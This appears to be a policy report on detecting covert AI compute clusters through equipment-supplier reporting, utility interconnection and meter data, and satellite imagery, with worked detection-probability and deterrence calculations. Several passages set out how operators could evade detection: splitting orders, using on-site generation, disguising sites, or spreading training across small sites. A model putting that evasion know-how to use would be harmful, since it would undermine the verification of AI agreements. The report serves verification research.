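# What Equipment Supplier Reporting Adds to Utility Records and Satellite Imagery in Detecting AI Clusters

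## Large AI clusters, their power equipment and what suppliers would report

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips working together at one site, with its power supply and cooling. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run them for customers. Training a leading model takes hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so a government that wants to license or limit the largest AI projects has to know where the clusters are. States that sign a treaty on AI also need to know where each other's clusters are.

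Most clusters leave plenty of records, which this report calls the baseline sources. The operator files an interconnection request, which is an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new load. The utility then meters the site, local authorities issue construction and air permits, and satellites photograph the buildings. A covert site is a cluster that its operator must declare but tries to hide, presumably from the baseline sources too.

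Supplier reporting would require makers and sellers of heavy power and cooling equipment to tell an authority about orders, buyers and destinations. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so somebody has to buy equipment to supply a cluster's power and remove its heat. Whether the requirement is worth imposing depends on how many covert sites it would expose that utility records and satellite imagery miss, and how much earlier it would expose the ones they catch.

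### From chips to megawatts

Clusters contain different chips, so analysts measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), the figure used in *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Institute for Progress equates 100 MW with the demand of roughly 75,000 homes, so 10 MW would supply about 7,500.

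The rule is too low for actual H100s. An NVIDIA data sheet gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, or 12.75 MW for 10,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives nearly the same ratio, with about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. These figures cover only the servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that network switches and other computing equipment add 14%, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40% to that total at peak. With both additions, 10,000 chips need about 20 MW (12.75 × 1.14 × 1.4). This result is rough because Epoch AI derived those factors largely from newer NVIDIA systems. It is still the more useful number for supplier reporting, because a buyer sizes the main transformers for the peak demand of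 the whole site.

Newer chips have the opposite effect. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for working sites, including those on its *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha* pages, and NVIDIA's published specification for a 100 MW site filled with its Rubin chips. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Site or design | Power | H100-equivalents | MW per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 21 |
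| Google Omaha, US | 237 MW | 199,000 | 11.9 |
| Colossus 2, US | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 8.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin design | 100 MW | about 354,000 | 2.8 |

The first three rows give the power of the computing equipment alone, so the whole sites need more. Ten megawatts could power fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents on Huawei's chips or about 35,000 on NVIDIA's newest. An authority that knows only a transformer's rating can estimate the computing capacity it powers to within a factor of about seven, or more closely if it can also guess the make of chip.

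The spread also shifts downward over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, which halves the power needed for a given amount of computing roughly every eighteen months. A reporting threshold in megawatts would have to fall at the same pace to keep covering clusters of the same computing capacity. As it fell, it would start to cover equipment that many other buildings use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cooling towers used in large data centers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and that a 1 MW site typically uses the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An operator with the latest chips could run 10,000 H100-equivalents with too little power demand to justify cooling towers. An operator limited to Chinese chips would need about 20 MW for the computing equipment and would have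 to order power and cooling equipment to match.

### The path of the electricity and the heat

A cluster can get electricity from the grid, from on-site generators, or from both. Ostrovsky reports that scarce grid connections have pushed AI companies toward on-site generation, typically with gas turbines. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because the power plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, relies on gas at first and connects to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A site that never connects would file no interconnection request, so the turbine order would matter much more for detecting it.

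Grid power arrives at high voltage because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. Large transformers in a substation next to the site lower the voltage, and smaller ones near the buildings lower it again. Switchgear, made up of cabinets of switches and circuit breakers, directs the current and cuts off any part that develops a fault. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* groups transformers and switchgear with cabling and power distribution units, which divide the supply among the racks.

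Large AI clusters also have backup power equipment. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply carry the load just after a failure, until diesel generators have started and can take over. Epoch AI notes that plans for one of the data centers in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 diesel generators.

A rack of current AI servers uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in an ordinary data center, and fans alone cannot remove that much heat. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Operators then commonly use one of two arrangements. A water-cooled chiller, which is a very large refrigerator, can move the heat to a second water loop that runs through a cooling tower, where evaporation removes it. Or an air-cooled chiller can blow outside air across its own coils, which saves water but uses more electricity.

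Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, with a combined capacity of about 210 MW, or 30 MW each. A covert site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than one tower of that size. The orders that could reveal such a site might therefore be very few, mixed in with thousands of similar orders for factories and office blocks.

The party that orders this equipment varies from project to project. A utility usually buys the equipment on its side of the meter. On the customer's side, the buyer may be the site's developer, a general contractor, or its electrical and mechanical subcontractors. Sometimes the operator buys directly. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reports that xAI acquired transformers from Chinese makers and the South Korean company Hyosung Hico. In Abilene,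 Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The buyer of record, meaning the party named on the order, could be any of these companies or a contractor that accounts of the project don't mention.

### Finding a site, sizing it and naming its user

"Detecting a cluster" can mean finding a site nobody knew about, estimating how much computing a known site holds, or working out who uses it. Supplier reports would help with some of these tasks much more than others.

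Epoch AI does all of this for sites that mostly make no effort to hide. It finds them through company announcements, news, third-party databases and satellite images, and sometimes by luck. A search for one Meta site, for example, turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A government could surely do better, since Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and gives priority to the largest sites. Still, the gaps are in finding sites, and a supplier's report of the delivery address for ten large chillers would give a government a place to look.

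Sizing is in better shape already. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image, estimates the capacity of each from features such as its fans, and calculates:

computing power in MW = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term corrects for heat from sources other than the computers. In principle, the estimated cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. An order record would replace the estimate with the manufacturer's rating, which would help modestly at most sites and more at buildings such as Amazon's standard design, whose cooling is hard to see from above. Neither method identifies the chips inside.

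The user of a cluster is the hardest fact to establish, and the one equipment orders help with least. OpenAI, for example, rents its computing principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even for Google's own site in Omaha, where the owner is certain, Epoch AI marks the user as "speculative". A transformer maker is further removed from the user than the chips' owner is, and often has no reason to ask who the user is.

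### Two forms of reporting

The duty could require suppliers to report every order above a set size, or only orders they find suspicious. The table lists the fields each option would need.

| | Routine report | Suspicious-order report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order above a set rating, or smaller orders that add up to it | The supplier's own doubts about an order or inquiry |
| Equipment | Type, model, rating, quantity | The same, as far as the buyer specified it |
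| Parties | Buyer of record, payer, stated end user | The same, and how the buyer proved its identity |
| Place and time | Delivery and installation addresses, order and delivery dates | The same, and any late change of destination |
| Purpose | A standard category, such as hospital or data center | Free text on what looked wrong and what the buyer answered |
| Later events | Cancellation, resale, redirection | Whether the supplier completed the sale |

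Routine reports let the authority match each item to a known, lawful site and follow up on whatever remains unmatched. For example, a new company might order two transformers from one maker and ten chillers from another, all for the same plot of land, which its papers describe as a cold-storage warehouse. Each order would make sense alone, but an authority with both records could see that the plot will have the electricity and cooling of a 10 MW cluster, and could ask whether a warehouse of that size needs them. If makers reported only suspicious orders, the authority would probably receive no report, because neither maker would see the other's order and a cold store is a good reason to buy chillers.

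Routine reporting would produce a large number of reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and cryptocurrency mines and factories buy the same equipment. Selective reports would be far fewer, and each would give a reason, but they depend on salespeople noticing something odd about a paying customer.

Both forms resemble existing practices. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that governments search customs records for unexplained movements of critical hardware and equipment. This resembles the routine form, although their main example is a surge in chip imports. They also propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, on the model of the suspicious activity reports that US banks file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes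 Enforcement Network. They note that one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million, but this example gives little indication of how many reports investigators had to read to find it.

### Who has proposed it, and how seriously

The most direct proposal for using supplier information takes up two sentences in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main scheme has six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. "Information from data center suppliers" appears in a separate list of 15 supplementary mechanisms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden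 data centers, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. They do not spell out a legal duty to report, or which thresholds and fields would apply.

Baker and colleagues call the 15 mechanisms supplementary because each seems either too limited in scope to complete any part of the verification task or clearly open to circumvention even when well implemented. They do not say which reason applies to suppliers, but both plausibly do, since equipment orders do not show what a cluster computes and a buyer can give a false purpose. They also observe that efforts to get around a weak mechanism can trigger a stronger one. For example, a state that puts a data center underwater to escape satellites must then hire one of the few companies with experience of building there, whose staff might talk. Their scheme therefore includes suppliers' documents in the supplementary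 list and suppliers' staff in the main layers, and they put more trust in the staff.

Other proposals concentrate on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), relies mainly on sales records from chip makers and distributors to track the supply chain. It includes cooling equipment among the features that make a large data center recognizable.

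Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including those of Baker, Wasil and Scher and their colleagues. Their table lists eight methods for detecting hidden capacity, including satellite surveillance, power monitoring and whistleblower protections. It does not list reports from equipment makers, though the paper mentions sales records in passing as one kind of information gathering. This omission is weak evidence against supplier reports, because Koopmanschap and Barten did not evaluate them, merged similar policies into broad categories, and left legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis. They concluded that detecting hidden capacity gets less attention than controlling known sites, and that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator tries to conceal them.

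The government reporting requirements discussed in this literature fall on parties other than equipment suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes know-your-customer checks by companies that rent out computing, and a requirement that AI companies report their large data centers. An operator can defeat a self-reporting requirement by staying silent. Supplier reporting would put the duty on a company that has its own business to protect and usually has no stake in keeping the cluster secret, though this advantage shrinks where the state hiding the cluster also controls the transformer factory.

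## How to calculate what another source of evidence adds

The fair measure of supplier reports is their marginal value, meaning what they would add to detection when the baseline sources are already in use. Those sources already reveal many clusters. When a chiller maker reports an order for a site that the authority has already spotted by satellite, for example, the report does not count as an added detection.

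### The added detection probability

As an illustration, take 100 covert sites, of which the baseline sources expose 90. Supplier reports can raise the total only by exposing some of the other ten. The conditional detection rate is the share of covert sites missed by the baseline sources that the added source would catch. If supplier reports would expose six of the ten, this rate is 60%, and total detection rises from 90% to 96%. In general:

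added detection probability = (1 − baseline detection rate) × conditional detection rate

| Baseline rate (illustrative) | Conditional rate (illustrative) | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 6 points | 96% |
| 90% | 20% | 2 points | 92% |
| 40% | 60% | 36 points | 76% |

If supplier reports detect 60% of the clusters that other sources miss, they add 36 percentage points to a 40% baseline detection rate but only 6 points to a 90% baseline. The same legal duty to report could therefore be nearly redundant for an authority with full utility records and recent satellite images, but very useful to one without them.

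The six-point gain cuts the number of hidden sites from ten to four, which is a bigger change than six points may sound. The drop in hidden sites is probably the better measure for a treaty that a single large covert site could defeat.

### When sources miss the same sites

An analyst who doesn't know the conditional rate might use the source's overall accuracy instead, meaning the share of all covert sites it would catch on its own. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose supplier reports would catch 60 of the 100 sites. Those 60 could include all ten that the baseline misses, or none of them, so an overall accuracy of 60% could mean a gain of anywhere from 0 to 10 points. If the baseline caught only 40 sites, the gain would be between 20 and 60 points. Overall accuracy is therefore least informative about the conditional rate when the baseline is strong.

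Doctors have the same problem when they add a diagnostic test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give a formula for the case where a positive result on either of two tests counts as a detection:

combined rate = a + (1 − a) × b − dependence term

Here a and b are the detection rates of the two tests used alone. The dependence term is the correlation between their results among people who have the disease, multiplied by √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). It is zero if the tests miss patients independently, positive if they tend to miss the same patients, and negative if each tends to detect patients the other misses.

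If the baseline catches 90% of sites and supplier reports catch 60%, the reports add six percentage points when their misses are independent of the baseline's. Even a modest tendency to miss the same sites removes most of that gain. A correlation of 0.27 cuts it to two points, as the middle row of the table shows, and a correlation of 0.41 eliminates it.

Fanshawe and colleagues show this happening in real patients who took a test for blood in the stool twice. The first round found nine of the ten colorectal cancers. If the repeat tests had been independent and equally accurate, the two rounds together should have found 99% of cancers. But the repeat test missed the same cancer, so the combined rate stayed at 90%. The repeat tests also added 48 false alarms to the 129 that the first round produced among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval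 for the combined rate runs from 60% to 98%), but the result is consistent with the simulations in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, where a second test generally added less once the model allowed for dependence between the tests.

A covert site could evade several sources at once for many reasons. A small site has little cooling equipment visible to satellites, and its operator places small orders that may fall below a reporting threshold. A state that controls both the utility and the transformer factory can withhold both their records.

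Dependence between sources can also help, for example with sites that never connect to the grid but have to order turbines. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* that negative dependence raises the second test's detection rate among cases the first test missed. If behind-the-meter sites make up most of what the baseline misses, supplier reports could detect a larger share of the missed sites than of all sites.

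Koopmanschap and Barten write that combining detection methods raises the chance of finding a cluster if the methods are independent, but they do not test whether they are. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) includes a similar warning about placing detectors, whose contributions can be added together only if each one watches a separate set of targets.

Measuring the dependence is hard because an authority normally confirms only the sites that some source has flagged. Suppose it has confirmed 45 covert sites from baseline sources and 30 from supplier reports, with 27 sites on both lists. That makes 48 sites, including three that only supplier reports exposed. If the sources are independent, the overlap implies that both missed two more sites, and the conditional rate is three out of five, or 60%. But if both missed twelve sites, the authority's records would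 be the same and the conditional rate would be three out of fifteen, or 20%. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible correlations when the data cannot determine the correlation. Estimates for supplier reporting should also use a range, probably including some fairly pessimistic values.

### Why most flags would be false

A source can help the authority find many covert sites and still lead it to flag far more lawful ones. Suppose suppliers report 100,000 orders, of which ten are for covert sites. The authority compares the orders with a list of known, lawful sites and flags any that do not match. If this check flags 60% of the covert orders and 1% of the lawful ones, the authority gets six true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.6% of its flags are true.

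The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detector tests. In its hypothetical example, ten of 10,000 government employees are spies, and the polygraph is more accurate than any real one. A setting sensitive enough to catch eight spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A less sensitive setting reduces the false alarms to 39 but catches only two spies. The National Research Council found that the ratio of false to true alarms depends far more on the base rate, meaning how common offenders are, than on the test's accuracy or setting.

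An authority can do little about the base rate of covert orders, but it can choose whether to work on missed orders or false alarms. In the illustration, catching all ten covert orders instead of six would raise the share of flags that are true to about 1%. Keeping the 60% hit rate and cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 6%. Axelsson (1999) similarly concluded, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for hackers.

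Reconciliation, the matching and follow-up that routine reports make possible, is the obvious way to remove false flags. If follow-up clears 99% of them, ten false flags remain beside the six true ones, so a little over 37% of the remaining flags are true. Follow-up also distinguishes equipment orders from lie detection. The National Research Council notes that doctors only occasionally screen for very rare conditions with imperfect tests, and then only when the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph has no such follow-up, whereas an official can check a chiller order by asking where the chillers went and then going to look.

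Pokharel and colleagues' simulation of Covid-19 screening illustrates the effect of a second check. Among 100,000 people, 50 of them infected, a rapid test would flag about 3,034, of whom only 35 have the virus. Given their accuracy figures, a laboratory test of those 3,034 would leave about 90 positives, roughly a third of them correct. But the two tests together detect 63% of infections, compared with 70% for the rapid test alone.

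Reconciliation would also remove some true flags, because a covert buyer may have convincing papers. If officials wrongly cleared two of the six flagged covert orders, only four of the remaining 14 flags would be true, and the share of covert orders caught would fall from 60% to 40%. The conditional detection rate should therefore count only sites still flagged after follow-up. A trial that ended before follow-up would overstate the rate.

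### When one more piece of evidence is decisive

Detection rates describe a source across many sites. An official deciding whether to inspect one particular site needs to know how far the evidence shifts the odds. The likelihood ratio gives that shift: it is how many times more often a signal appears at a covert site than at a lawful one. For independent signals, the official multiplies:

final odds = prior odds × ratio of one signal × ratio of the other

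Suppose the odds that a plot holds a covert site start at 1 to 1,000. A satellite image then shows heavy cooling equipment, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds rise to 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. Next, the authority finds an unmatched order for the same plot. In the earlier illustration, an unmatched order appears in 60% of covert cases and 1% of lawful ones before any follow-up, so its likelihood ratio is 60. The odds rise to 1,200 to 1,000, a probability of about 55%.

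If the authority inspects whenever the probability exceeds 30% (also an illustrative figure), the order was decisive, meaning that the authority would have acted in time only with it. Any order with a ratio above about 21 would have been enough to prompt an inspection.

The image was decisive too, since the order alone would have given a probability of only about 6%. Because several sources can be decisive in the same case, adding up their decisive contributions would count some successes more than once. Strong evidence is also not always decisive. An image with a likelihood ratio of 600 would put the probability at 37.5% by itself, which is already enough to send inspectors. The unmatched order would then raise it to 97%, which might reassure a judge or a treaty partner but would not change the decision to inspect.

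This test comes from the standard idea in decision analysis that information has value when it can change what somebody does. Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, separates the value of a particular piece of evidence from the value of perfect information, which averages over everything the decision-maker might learn. Decisiveness in one case is like the value of a particular piece of evidence. To justify a permanent reporting duty, a government needs the average value over all cases, including the many where the reports change nothing, minus the costs. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* makes this calculation for medicine. It defines the net benefit of two tests as the value of their information, minus the cost of the first test, which every patient takes, minus the cost of the second multiplied by the chance that a patient needs it. Changing the order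 of the tests affects the total cost but not the information. By the same logic, an authority should start with whichever check is cheap and leaves the fewest sites for the expensive one.

The inspection threshold also determines how often supplier reports can change the decision to inspect. A 30% threshold makes sense if missing a covert site is about 2.3 times as bad as inspecting a lawful one. If missing one were 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 1%, and the 2% probability from the image alone would be enough to justify an inspection. Supplier reports matter most where inspections are politically or legally difficult but still possible, because the authority then needs strong grounds to act.

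Images can mislead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a nuclear reactor but belonged to a hotel. An analyst with records of equipment orders could presumably have told the two apart. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of data center equipment to find undeclared sites, and also lists inspections for undeclared items.

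This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, and at lawful sites they may well not be. A lawful plot with heavy cooling in the satellite image is more likely than the average plot to be a new factory, a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. Such look-alikes also order large transformers and might be missing from the authority's list. If unmatched orders turn up at 5% of them instead of 1%, the order's likelihood ratio, given the image, falls from 60 to 12. The final probability then falls from 55% to about 19%, and the authority would not inspect. In this example, a false alarm rate of 2.8% among look-alikes is enough to keep the probability below the threshold.

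Analysts can handle such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which, with probabilities attached. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models a fictional inspection in which one state checks whether a boxed object is a nuclear weapon, based on a design by researchers at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The network covers what is in the box, how the inspectors choose their measuring devices, and how those devices work. A network for covert clusters could include building type and power source as shared causes of what appears in images and order records. It would still need probabilities for those links, and nobody has a large set of known covert sites from which to estimate them.

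Finding no unmatched order is weaker evidence than finding one. With the same 60% and 1% rates, finding none lowers the chance of a covert site from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500. The National Research Council worried that security officials treated employees who passed a polygraph as cleared, and warned against relaxing other precautions because of negative results. An authority would make the same mistake if it cut its satellite budget because suppliers had reported nothing unusual.

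### Earlier warning and deterrence

Supplier reports can also be useful for sites that the baseline would eventually find, if they reveal those sites sooner. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004), the inspector wants first to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose.

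The formula for added detection can account for a deadline if the baseline rate is the share of covert sites that the baseline sources expose in time. Suppose those sources eventually expose 90% of sites, but only 40% before the chips start running. If supplier reports would expose 60% of the remaining sites before that date, they add 36 percentage points of timely detection, even though they might add only six points, or two, to the eventual total. An average lead time would not show this, because six months' notice matters much more when it moves discovery from after the deadline to before it than when it doesn't.

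*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model by Aumann and Lindell in which deterrence depends on how likely a violator is to be caught and how much it would then lose. In a simple version, a violator gains G if it stays hidden and loses L if the authority catches it. With a detection probability p, the violator expects to lose by cheating when G/L is less than p/(1 − p). A 90% chance of detection therefore deters violators whose gain is less than nine times their loss, and a 96% chance raises that limit to 24 times. The six points that looked small in the table could deter a violator whose gain falls between those limits. With a 40% baseline, adding 36 points raises the limit from 0.67 to about 3.2 times the loss.

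But the violator has to believe those probabilities. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening might deter some spies because people believed it worked, whatever its real accuracy, though it noted the lack of scientific evidence about deterrence. Announcing a policy in advance may help. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has to spread a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to a randomized plan, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. For supplier reporting, the equivalent might be a published promise to check a random share of matched orders as well as the unmatched ones.

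A reporting scheme that successfully deters covert sites will have none to find. In a presentation on International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, Krieger counts safeguards as effective if a state's best strategy is to behave legally. By that standard, a scheme that exposed no covert sites in ten years might have worked perfectly or failed completely, and it would be impossible to tell which from its records alone.

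### How evaders adapt

Figures from past cases describe violators who did not expect the new source. Once reporting starts, a careful operator will change how it buys equipment, and the conditional detection rate will fall. The National Research Council raised the same concern about polygraphs, saying that countermeasures are most worrying when used by serious offenders with strong incentives and ample resources.

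Nuclear safeguards research deals with this by assuming that the other side responds as well as it can. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers detectors meant to reveal whether a country has diverted nuclear material. The inspectors want to keep false alarms below 5%, so the country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible. The paper therefore rates the method by the detection probability it can guarantee whatever the country does. By this standard, a planner would judge supplier reporting by the purchasing route it covers worst. That seems right for a state with years to prepare, but probably too harsh for a company in a hurry, which may have to buy whatever equipment is available.

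Adapting to detection also creates difficulties for the evader. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that no single detection method rules out hiding a cluster under the sea, but several layers together make it substantially harder. It also concludes that using underwater sites would probably be a much harder way to evade a treaty than alternatives such as underground sites. Better detection of one route therefore adds little if an easier route stays open, and more if every remaining route is slow, expensive or conspicuous.

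A full estimate compares total detection before the new source with total detection after evaders have responded. With the 90% baseline and the 60% conditional rate, total detection is 96% before evaders respond. If all evaders then move to purchasing routes where reports catch only 10% of the sites that the baseline misses, and nothing else changes, detection falls to 91%. But if those routes also lengthen construction and leave more people aware of the project, the baseline sources might catch 93%, for a total of 93.7%. Supplier reports would then directly expose only 0.7% of the covert sites, but the duty to report would have raised detection by 3.7 points from the original 90%. Some other checks may also remain useful after evaders adapt. Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks could work even if a violator split its AI development over relatively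 small clusters, which would need smaller equipment orders.

States have options that companies lack. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe governments that hedge by building up legal capabilities, hide a weapons program, or sprint openly for a bomb. A sudden improvement in detection might make a hiding state pause, give up its program, or sprint. They also observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises, while the technologies that help evaders improve more steadily. For example, the exposure of the A.Q. Khan nuclear smuggling network led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data. If the detection of covert AI clusters follows the same pattern, the conditional rate of supplier reporting would be highest soon after the reporting duty takes effect, then decline until the authority revised its thresholds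 and equipment lists.

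## What grid connection requests and utility meter data reveal

When a cluster runs on grid power, its utility has an interconnection request and, once the chips are running, meter readings. The request provides earlier warning, but only the meter readings show how much electricity the site uses.

### From application to power

A company that wants to connect a large site in the US normally starts by telling the local utility the site's location, its expected peak demand and the date when the company wants power. Engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what upgrades the connection would need. The company and the utility then sign an agreement, and the utility builds the connection and switches it on.

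The details vary because states regulate retail sales of electricity, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. One of them is PJM, whose region includes the data centers of northern Virginia. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules lack a clear application process and a definition of a large load. All six operators filed proposals in mid-November, according to Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026), so the federal rules are still changing.

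FERC's orders do not cover the main Texas grid, which has its own rules. The table's federal column draws on the PJM order and on *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a summary of all six orders by the law firm White & Case. The Texas column draws on a Texas House committee text of Senate Bill 6 and on the March 2026 draft rules, as described in Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* and Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

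| | FERC's preliminary position | Texas bill and draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW or more, connecting above 69 kilovolts | 75 MW or more, unless the regulator chooses a lower figure |
| Application | Non-refundable fee, details of the load, similar pending requests | $50,000 per MW non-refundable fee, similar requests in Texas |
| Study | 60 to 90 days | Many projects in one batch |
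| Operation | Hourly load forecasts, live readings, remote disconnection | Full refund of security only after five years at the contracted peak |
| Access to the information | Searchable public data on large loads and upgrade costs | Regulator must stop utilities from sharing the disclosures |

None of these items identifies the chips or their user, and the applicant may not be the cluster's operator. Under PJM's rules, a utility can request transmission service on behalf of the large customer, so a grid operator can know less than the utilities it serves. In January, PJM (2026) listed improvements to its load forecasts, including an expectation that others would share the necessary information about large loads with it. In Texas, the Sierra Club suggested that a new reporting rule also collect data on backup generators. The regulator declined, according to the Texas Secretary of State, because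 this was outside the scope of the rulemaking and might burden the companies reporting.

The size thresholds leave some very large clusters outside these rules. By the ratios given earlier, a site that draws just under 50 MW could hold about 25,000 H100s, or enough of NVIDIA's Rubin chips to equal about 177,000 H100s. White & Case note that the Department of Energy had suggested a threshold of 20 MW. Smaller sites still have to apply to their local utility, but they presumably have to disclose less.

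When a site does file a connection request, the request can give long warning. Gayed says that a large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and that grid approval has been taking years. The warning will shrink if the interconnection reforms succeed. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to review new customers and new power plants together in a single year.

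### Requests for sites that nobody builds

Many grid connection requests never lead to a building. Filing one used to cost almost nothing, so developers requested power for sites they might never build, or asked several utilities to supply the same project and kept the best offer. FERC worries that such requests delay studies and distort forecasts. They would also give an authority looking for AI clusters many false leads.

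Higher fees should shorten the list of connection requests. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, has proposed a non-refundable application fee of $250,000. The draft Texas fee would come to $3.75 million for a 75 MW site. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) also planned to keep "phantom" load out of its forecasts by looking for financial commitments, control of the site and disclosure of duplicate requests. These measures discourage applicants who are unsure about building, but they would have little effect on a covert operator who intends to build and describes the site as something else.

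Disclosure of duplicate requests helps only if the authority can tell who is behind each one. The Texas bill covers similar requests within the state and lets applicants anonymize competitively sensitive details. FERC's version covers similar requests on behalf of the same customer. But developers often create a separate company for each project, so the authority would need to know who owns those companies to link their requests. It could not treat every such company as suspicious, because developers also use them for ordinary reasons, such as borrowing against a single site or keeping their plans from competitors.

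### What a meter adds

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that about 85% of commercial meters in the US record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour. An authority could use these readings to calculate a site's average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak and shows how steadily the site uses electricity. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock should be above 0.9.

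PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers draw much less power when they open than they do after expanding to full capacity. Meter readings from a cluster's first months could therefore make it look like a medium-sized factory.

Utilities already search meter data for hidden loads. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts (kW) to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice.

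In a larger case, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut annual theft by over 80%. Parshall estimates that at the peak about 4,000 sites drew 20 to 40 kW each.

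This success may not carry over to AI clusters, because BC Hydro was looking for electricity that nobody had paid for. A covert cluster that pays its bills creates no gap between the power supplied and the power metered, so the authority has to recognize its load profile among those of lawful customers.

### Training spread over small sites

A developer could also train a model across several small sites instead of building a large one. In a training method called DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model, trains it for several steps and exchanges updates with the others. Parshall, who calls these sites islands, investigated whether US grid data could expose them. The smallest islands in the analysis have 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

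A working H100 server uses about 1 kW per chip, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling, so a 16-chip island draws about 26 kW. That is about as much as 20 American households, so the island would be very hard to hide on a residential meter. It would be easier to hide in a commercial building, because about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million average more than 25 kW. Newer chips would make more buildings suitable, since Parshall estimates that some recent NVIDIA systems provide the same computing capacity with 15 to 18 kW.

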